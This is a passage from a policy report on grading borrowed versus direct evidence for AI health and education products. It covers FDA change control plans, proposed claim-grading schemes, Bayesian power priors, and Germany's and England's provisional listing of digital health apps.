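- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, any retraining, the tests, the results an update must achieve and how the company will release it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then release an update under the plan only if the update is covered and passes its tests. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover normally needs a new submission.

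If Lindle's maker sought FDA authorization for Lindle to treat anxiety, its plan might let it retrain its detector for suicidal messages to keep up with new slang. The company might have to show that each update catches all 3,000 messages in a new test set. By the rule of three, that would indicate that the detector misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such messages. The test messages should be new each time, or the company could gradually fit its software to the test.

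These plans improve on the EU's reference-model rule because the company and the regulator agree on the test and the passing result before the update exists, so the company can't choose a convenient benchmark or margin after seeing the scores. US law also guards against gradual drift. If a later device uses an updated one as its 510(k) predicate, the FDA compares the later device with the version originally authorized, before any changes under the plan.

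The approach works best for narrow changes. Retraining a detector of suicidal messages, for example, has a clear purpose, and the company can measure the result. Replacing Lindle's whole language model could change the app's advice, tone and memory of earlier conversations all at once, and nobody could list every consequence in advance. If a plan were broad enough to permit that change, the FDA would have little idea of what it was approving.

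## How regulators and evaluators could grade borrowed and direct evidence

Regulators have separate rules for copied drugs, successive devices and updated models, but many AI products fit none of them. A school or health service considering an AI tutor or chatbot still has to weigh a large trial of a similar product against a small study of the product itself. Insurers, companies, courts and regulators have favored four different policies.

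### Four policies on borrowed evidence

Germany's public health insurers would accept only tests of the product itself. Their national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), objects to a rule that makes insurers pay for some health apps before the makers have proved a benefit. It argues that members' contributions shouldn't subsidize companies. Accepting only direct tests is easy to apply as a policy and gives every company a reason to test its product. But if regulators applied it to every product, they would have to ignore good evidence. Every generic drug would need its own trial of effectiveness, and some patients in those trials would get a placebo instead of a medicine that doctors already know works.

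Regulators of generic drugs accept borrowed evidence once a company has shown that its product is equivalent to the one in the trial. Supporters argue that repeating the trial would waste money and put volunteers at risk for an answer that doctors already have. This policy depends on a measurement that predicts the drug's effect, such as its level in the blood. The EU's reference-model rule applies the same idea to AI, but the measurements are less certain.

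Some developers want regulators to accept a sound mechanism as evidence, as long as the company keeps checking the results. Ieso, which makes an app for anxiety and depression called Velora, argued for this policy in a piece published by Behavioral Health Tech. It wants regulators to reward fidelity to proven treatments even as the technology changes, and to "credential companies, not static products". Ieso tests Velora on artificial patients before each update. AI programs then monitor real conversations and flag some for clinicians to review, and users fill in standard questionnaires. Ieso has a commercial interest in this policy, and without a comparison group its questionnaires can't separate the app's effect from ordinary recovery.

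The FDA has proposed something similar for very rare genetic diseases, where a comparison group may be impossible. RAPS's *Experts discusses need to modernize evidentiary models in rare diseases* reports on a paper that suggests using the agency's framework to allow more causal inference, statistical methods for estimating what would have happened without the treatment.

The most permissive policy lets companies make claims if they disclose the basis. Its supporters argue that adults can weigh evidence for themselves, and that banning claims keeps useful information from them. An American appeals court accepted part of this argument in *Pearson v. Shalala* in 1999. It ruled that the FDA couldn't prohibit certain health claims for supplements without considering whether a disclaimer would prevent deception.

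Disclaimers often don't work, though. In 2008, Wendy Reinhardt Kapsak and colleagues reported that consumers had trouble telling four levels of scientific support apart, especially when food labels used only words. Letter grades were easier to tell apart, but people also took them as a sign of the food's quality and safety.

Each policy suits some products better than others. Disclosure may be enough for a vocabulary quiz, and an equivalence test suits a close copy. Follow-up after an early release is easiest to defend when patients have no alternative. A therapy chatbot for millions of teenagers has plenty of possible trial participants and could do serious harm, so it is reasonable for the insurers to demand direct tests.

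### Three published proposals

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes matching the wording of a claim to its evidence. The paper is about AI systems that do scientific research, but the idea works for product claims too. Each claim has a strength, a boundary (the people or conditions it covers) and a modal status, such as whether something may happen or does happen. Every claim that the evidence supports also has a "paired non-claim", a stronger statement that the evidence doesn't support. For example, if a robotic laboratory has made its target materials, its operators may report that, but they may not report that the materials are ready for use.

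Li calls the gap between a claim and its evidence "epistemic debt". A company can remove it by finding better evidence or making a more modest claim. The maker of Lindle, the invented anxiety chatbot, could drop the word "lasting", limit its claim to adults and say that the app "may" help. Li only outlines how claims should match evidence, so evaluators in each field would have to decide how much evidence each wording needs.

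*The Evidence Ladder* (Bouzoukas, 2025) instead ranks the proof behind AI systems that judge or advise people:

| Level | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own lab tests and success stories | Whether the system works for real people in varied conditions |
| 2 | Simulations and tests on past cases | Long-term behavior, side effects and how users adapt |
| 3 | An independent audit or peer review | How the system behaves inside real institutions |
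| 4 | A monitored field trial that can be reversed | Whether the result holds in other places, times and communities |
| 5 | Certification with continuing review | Nothing listed, because the review continues |

The level of evidence a system needs depends on how serious its decisions are and how easily people can reverse them. Level 1 or 2 is enough for product recommendations that users can ignore. A study aid that people can easily override needs Level 2 or 3. A tool that decides welfare payments or exam grades needs a Level 4 trial, followed by Level 5.

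Bouzoukas also wants evaluators to ask who the evidence came from, which is the people-and-setting link, since a company may test a tool in a large, well-funded hospital and then sell it to clinics with too few staff. But the ladder is a single scale, so it can't show which link is weak. The ladder's checklist for a Level 4 trial covers monitoring, complaints and stopping rules but doesn't require a control group, so a product could pass without anyone knowing whether it helped.

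A safety case is an explicit, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides safety cases into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. It distinguishes seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal (such as mathematical proofs), model-based and operational.

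Comparative evidence is often borrowed. A developer may argue that its system is no worse than the human or automated system it replaces, though nobody formally certified the old one. Lee and colleagues also point out that an app's owner may not control updates to the underlying model, so the version that evaluators approved can be replaced without notice. Their categories describe evidence without ranking it, so an evaluator still has to judge whether a mechanistic argument and a few tests are enough.

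### A proposed grading scheme

The following scheme is a proposal that no regulator has adopted or tested. It uses Li's idea of matching words to evidence and Bouzoukas's idea of matching evidence to stakes, and it adds a separate rating for each transfer link. An evaluator would work through these steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, with the people, period and product version it covers, and grade benefit and safety claims separately.
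2. Rate the source study as strong, moderate or weak evidence for what it measured. GRADE's criteria would do, apart from indirectness, which the next step covers.
3. Rate each of the four transfer links.
4. Decide which links are essential. A link is essential unless there is evidence that a mismatch wouldn't change the result.
5. Find the lowest rating among the source study and the essential links. The grade can't be higher than this.
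6. Choose wording that fits the grade, and add a non-claim.
7. Check whether the grade is high enough for the stakes.
8. List the changes to the product that would make the grade lapse.

The link ratings need definitions that two evaluators could apply in the same way:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | Nothing relevant differs, or a test has shown that the difference is too small to matter |
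| Moderate | Something differs, but studies of similar products suggest that it seldom changes the result |
| Weak | There is only a plausible argument that the difference doesn't matter |
| Broken | A known difference would probably remove or reverse the effect, or the company can't explain why it wouldn't |

If an essential link is broken, the grade is "none". All four links are strong in direct evidence, so its grade depends only on the quality of the study. A poor study of the product can therefore rank below an excellent trial of something very similar. For example, GRADE reviewers preferred trials of warfarin in other patients to weak studies of heart valves.

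Averaging the ratings could give an acceptable grade even if one broken link made the evidence useless. Using the lowest rating as the grade avoids this problem but can still be too generous, because small doubts about several links add up. An evaluator should therefore lower a moderate grade to weak if three or more links are only moderate.

For an anxiety app, the permitted wording might look like this:

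| Benefit grade | Claim | Non-claim printed beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | "Reduced anxiety in adults over eight weeks" | "Not tested in teenagers or for longer use" |
| Moderate | "Likely to reduce anxiety in adults, based on trials of a similar program" | "This app has not had its own trial" |
| Weak | "Uses exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy" | "No study has shown that this app reduces anxiety" |
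| None | "Chat about everyday worries" | "Not shown to treat any condition" |

A safety grade should specify the harm, how rare the evidence shows it to be, and how long people used the product. Duration matters because some harms build up slowly. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's replies does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. For example, an assistant might reassure a user every day in messages that each look harmless, while the user gradually stops considering other views. They present this as a risk to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system.

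Regulators and evaluators should always treat the version link as essential for safety claims. They should give an argument from mechanism no more than a weak safety grade, unless a barrier completely blocks the route to harm.

The minimum grade would rise with the stakes:

| Stakes | Example | Minimum benefit grade | Minimum safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and easy to reverse | A vocabulary quiz | None, if the wording is honest | Weak |
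| Medium | A tutor that replaces some lessons for a term | Weak, with a trial under way | Moderate |
| High or hard to reverse | An app that treats a disorder | Moderate, and strong by a fixed deadline | Strong |

A grade should lapse after any change that could lower one of its ratings, such as a new language model, a memory feature, a younger group of users or the removal of human staff. The earlier trial then becomes borrowed evidence, and the evaluator rates the version link again. A company with a good trial and a careful comparison of the two versions might keep a moderate benefit grade. Regulators could approve some updates in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans.

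### Discounting a source study with a power prior

Evaluators can also express their doubts about borrowed evidence as a number. Bayesian statistics combines what researchers believed before a study, called the prior, with the study's data. The result is called the posterior. A power prior includes the source study in the calculation but reduces its influence:

posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ | product data) × L(θ | source data)ʷ × initial prior(θ)

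Here θ is the product's true effect, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well each possible effect fits the data. The weight w ranges from 0, where the source study doesn't count, to 1, where each of its participants counts as much as a participant in the product study.

Suppose a large trial of human therapy found an effect of 0.5 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.1. A small study of a chatbot found 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. If the errors follow a bell curve and the initial prior is flat, meaning that it favors no value, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

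(w × 0.5 / 0.1² + 0.1 / 0.2²) / (w / 0.1² + 1 / 0.2²) = (50w + 2.5) / (100w + 25)

| Weight on the source study | Combined estimate | 95% credible interval | Chance that the effect exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.60 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.01 to 0.57 | 70% |
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.29 to 0.49 | 31% |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect if the prior and the weight are right. Standard errors of this size would come from about 400 people in the therapy trial and 100 in the chatbot study. At a weight of 0.2, the 400 people in the therapy trial count as 80.

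The choice of weight can decide whether the data show a clear benefit. The interval excludes zero once the weight is above about 0.22, so a company could claim a clear benefit from the same data by arguing for 0.25 instead of 0.2.

Giving the therapy trial less weight also can't correct for a known loss of effect, because the trial still pulls the estimate toward 0.5. By most estimates, CBT for depression loses a third or more of its effect without a human helper. If the same is true of this treatment, the evaluator should first lower the 0.5 and then give it less weight to account for the remaining doubt. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) allows this kind of correction if there is reliable evidence of the size of the bias.

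The agency calls power priors simple to use but warns that a fixed weight may perform worse than methods that borrow less when the two studies disagree. One such method is a mixture prior. An evaluator could give the therapy trial a 50% chance of applying to the chatbot, and otherwise assume only that the effect is around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The chatbot's result of 0.1 barely changes the chance that the trial applies, lowering it to 48%. A result of −0.1 would have lowered it to 11%. The method protects well against a large conflict between the studies, but a small product study may not reveal a moderate one.

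The FDA already accepts some borrowed evidence. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated gut infections, based partly on an analysis that combined the main trial with an earlier trial of the same product. For children's medicines, the agency warns that adult data given full weight would often overwhelm the results in children, whatever those results were. A large CBT trial could overwhelm a small chatbot study in the same way.

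The draft guidance, which covers drugs and biological products, is not yet final. The Federal Register (2026) invited comments until March 13, and a program for a September conference, the American Statistical Association's *FDA's CDER and CBER PDUFA VII Guidance on Use of Bayesian Methodology* (2026), still called it a draft. According to Wilson, Mortillo and Sankaran, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the FDA's device center, which reviews medical software, hasn't adopted the guidance. The center has had its own Bayesian guidance since 2010.

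Under the draft, the company proposes and justifies the prior before the trial and discusses it with the FDA. The agency also suggests that companies could sometimes choose the borrowing method before seeing the results of the trials they will borrow from, and that a formal survey of experts could help decide how much to borrow.

An independent panel should set the weight given to borrowed evidence, because the company profits from a high one. The panel should include both statisticians and people who know the treatment, and it should set the weight before anyone sees the product's results. If a link is broken, the weight should be zero. The company should have to publish the estimate at several weights, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the panel's choice.

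### Grades for three products

Under the proposed scheme, Lindle, the AI tutor and a fine-tuned medical model would fare as follows:

| Claim | Source study | Weakest essential link | Grade | What the company could say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindle brings "lasting calm" | Trial of CBT with therapists: strong | Intervention: broken | None | "Chat about everyday worries" |
| Lindle is "a safe place to talk" | Pilot with 200 users: weak | Version: broken | None | "Not tested for use in a crisis" |
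| Pupils learn more with the tutor | Experiments on spaced practice: strong | Outcome: weak | Weak | "Built around spaced practice; effect on exam scores not yet tested" |
| The medical model is as safe as the original | Safety test of the original: moderate | Version: broken | None | The result of a test on the fine-tuned model |

Lindle's intervention link is broken because the app reassures people instead of having them face their fears. To raise the grade, the company would have to change the app or run a trial of it, since better evidence for CBT wouldn't help. The pilot can't support the safety claim because it used an older model and was far too small to reveal a rare harm. An app that attracts anxious teenagers needs a strong safety grade, so under this scheme Lindle couldn't be sold to them yet.

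The tutor is in a better position. If the school's checks of the version on sale show that pupils keep using it and try to answer before they see the solution, the intervention link could be rated moderate. The outcome link is still weak, because most of the experiments tested memory for words and facts instead of mathematical problem-solving. A school could reasonably use the tutor for a term, provided it meets the safety minimum and half the classes start later. Comparing the two groups of classes would provide the first direct evidence on the tutor.

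Testing the medical model directly is easier than arguing that the original model's results apply to it. Three fine-tuned versions of one small Llama model were less safe than the original by very different amounts, and nobody could have predicted those amounts from the original's results. A developer can put the original's test questions to its own version in a day or so and publish the result. This test would only cover single answers to dangerous questions. Showing that patients who use the model make better decisions would need a study with people.

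### Germany's provisional listing

Germany has tried time-limited acceptance on a large scale. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps that the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has listed, and public insurers pay for them. An app with proven benefit is listed permanently. A lower-risk app without proof can be listed provisionally if its maker gives a plausible case for a benefit. The maker then normally has 12 months to prove the benefit, and 24 at most. Apps in the higher risk class IIb must have proof from the start.

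GKV-Spitzenverband's report gives the results up to the end of 2025:

| Route | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, then permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, then removed | 16 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Total | 74 |

Of the 50 apps that had finished their trial period, 34 (68%) earned a permanent place, though a fifth of those 34 ended with a narrower range of uses than they started with. The insurers stress that only 14 of the 74 apps had proof when they entered. Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026), in *DiGA-Report 2025*, published by the app makers' association, cite the same 34 successes as evidence that the trial period is important.

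Both readings are fair. Without provisional listing, many of the 34 apps would have reached patients later or not at all. But about a third of the apps with a plausible case couldn't prove a benefit, even though their makers ran the studies and had a strong incentive to succeed. One was the prescription version of MindDoc, an app with a published randomized trial. This is a warning for buyers of products with only a logic model, which may well fail more often because no regulator has screened most of them.

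The success rate may also be falling. According to *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications (DiGAs) Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare*, 74% of the 38 trials completed by February 2025 succeeded. If the two counts are comparable, only about half of the next 12 succeeded.

Permanent listing doesn't settle every question about an app either. In a foreword to the makers' report, Karl Broich, the head of the Federal Institute, notes that makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomized trials. He also cites a 2025 review of 23 studies, which found that the studies varied widely in design, outcomes and length, and concluded that readers should check the reported effects for bias.

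The main problem has been money. Makers set their own price for the first year. These prices averaged €544 at last count, while negotiated prices average €227. The negotiated price applies from the 13th month, so makers often must repay the difference after a long trial period. If an app fails, the maker must normally repay everything it received after the first year but keeps the first year's income. Insurers paid nearly €8 million in first-year fees for apps that later failed. Nine makers have become insolvent, and more than €25 million in claims for removed apps is at risk.

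Deadlines have slipped too. The institute listed the migraine app sinCephalea in October 2022 and removed it after 24 months because it saw no proof of benefit. A court ordered the app back onto the list while the maker sued. The maker then became insolvent, and a higher court's decision led to the app's removal in January 2026. Insurers had paid €690 per prescription for more than three years and may lose over €10 million.

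The industry association BVMed calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and says some evidence requirements are unclear or very high. Insurers and makers both dislike a rule, in force since February 2026, that requires makers to measure and report how patients fare. Makers will report how long and how often people use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026) explains that the results will directly affect prices. Both sides expect a lot of paperwork and little insight. Without a control group, the data can't show that an app works, but a sudden drop in use after an update would be a good reason to recheck the version link.

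Germany also uses provisional listing for digital care applications, which support people who need long-term care. Under rules in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official law gazette, a maker that applies for a trial listing must at least submit a systematic analysis of data on the use of its own product, so borrowed evidence alone isn't enough to get one.

The German record could also provide a first test of the proposed grading scheme. Evaluators who didn't know the outcomes could grade the 50 apps on the evidence available when each app entered the list. If apps with links rated stronger succeeded no more often than the rest, the link ratings would need to change.

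### NICE's early value assessments

In England, NICE uses early value assessments for promising technologies with limited evidence. It can recommend a product for use while the company and the health service collect more data, or recommend it only for research.

NICE, for example, assessed six digital therapies for depression that use materials from CBT. A trained practitioner supports the patients who use each product, so evidence for guided CBT is a closer match than it would be for an app that people use alone. In 2023, NICE conditionally recommended Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression. It recommended the other three, including the AI-based app Wysa, only for research.

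Two of the three recommended products soon became unavailable. The health service had lost access to Beating the Blues by February 2024, and Deprexis had left the UK by January 2025. A plan to collect evidence is of little use if the product is gone before the data are collected, whatever the reason. NICE has so far recommended very few digital mental health products for routine use.

The two countries divide the risk differently. Germany guarantees makers an income during the trial period, which attracts products but leaves insurers with the losses. A NICE recommendation does not guarantee payment, as ieso complains, so the public risks less money but small companies have less reason to stay. A middle course would pay a modest fixed price during the trial period and more after proof of benefit, with no extensions beyond the deadline.

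### Objections to grading

The grading scheme doesn't require a company to repeat a full trial for every update, which would be impractical. Developers often object that a trial takes longer than the life of a model, and Ieso argues that a company has to freeze its app during a trial and that any later update could invalidate the result. A company could run one good trial and then compare later versions with the version in that trial. It could also assign new users at random to the old or the new version. If the two versions were equally good, it would need about 1,600 users in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations, and a popular app could recruit them quickly. Ieso's tests on artificial patients are useful for catching obvious faults before release, but simulated patients have been a poor guide to how real people do.

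Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. The insolvencies in Germany show how fragile some of them are, and proof doesn't guarantee sales. Pear Therapeutics, an example Ieso gives, invested heavily in FDA approval and still went bankrupt when too few doctors and insurers adopted its products. Bouzoukas suggests shared templates, pooled test suites and open sets of difficult cases. Health services or schools could also run joint trials. With 100 people in each group, testing five products against one shared control group would take 600 participants instead of the 1,000 needed for five separate trials. A company that can't afford any trial can still sell a low-risk product with modest wording. But patients who use a small company's treatment for a serious disorder need the same protection as a large company's patients.

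The objection that people will die if a product is delayed depends on what they would do without it. The FDA's draft mentions comparing the loss from approving an ineffective drug with the loss from refusing an effective one. If a product brings a benefit B when it works and causes a loss H when it doesn't, for example by delaying other treatment, accepting it is worthwhile when the chance that it works is above H / (B + H).

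A 70% chance of a useful effect could justify offering the chatbot to people on a long waiting list, but not as a replacement for therapy. For people who have no other treatment, the loss if the chatbot fails might be a quarter of the benefit if it works, so any chance above 20% would justify access. For people who would give up an effective therapist, the loss might be three times the benefit, so the chance would have to be above 75%. Regulators would have to count serious harms separately, and early access should end on a fixed date unless the company has produced the evidence.

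Companies can also use grades as marketing. GKV-Spitzenverband reports that some German app makers advertised "clinically confirmed efficacy" while their apps were still only provisionally listed. Others used stories from patients whose results were far better than the trial average. Developers can also tune a product to an audit. Bouzoukas proposes countering this with surprise audits and changing sets of test cases.

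Regulators could make a badge less misleading by requiring companies to replace the letter or star with the full claim, its non-claim, the tested version and an expiry date. Kapsak and colleagues' results suggest that many people would still misread the wording, so regulators should test it on ordinary buyers first. They would also have to monitor advertisements and penalize companies that display a lapsed grade or leave out the non-claim.
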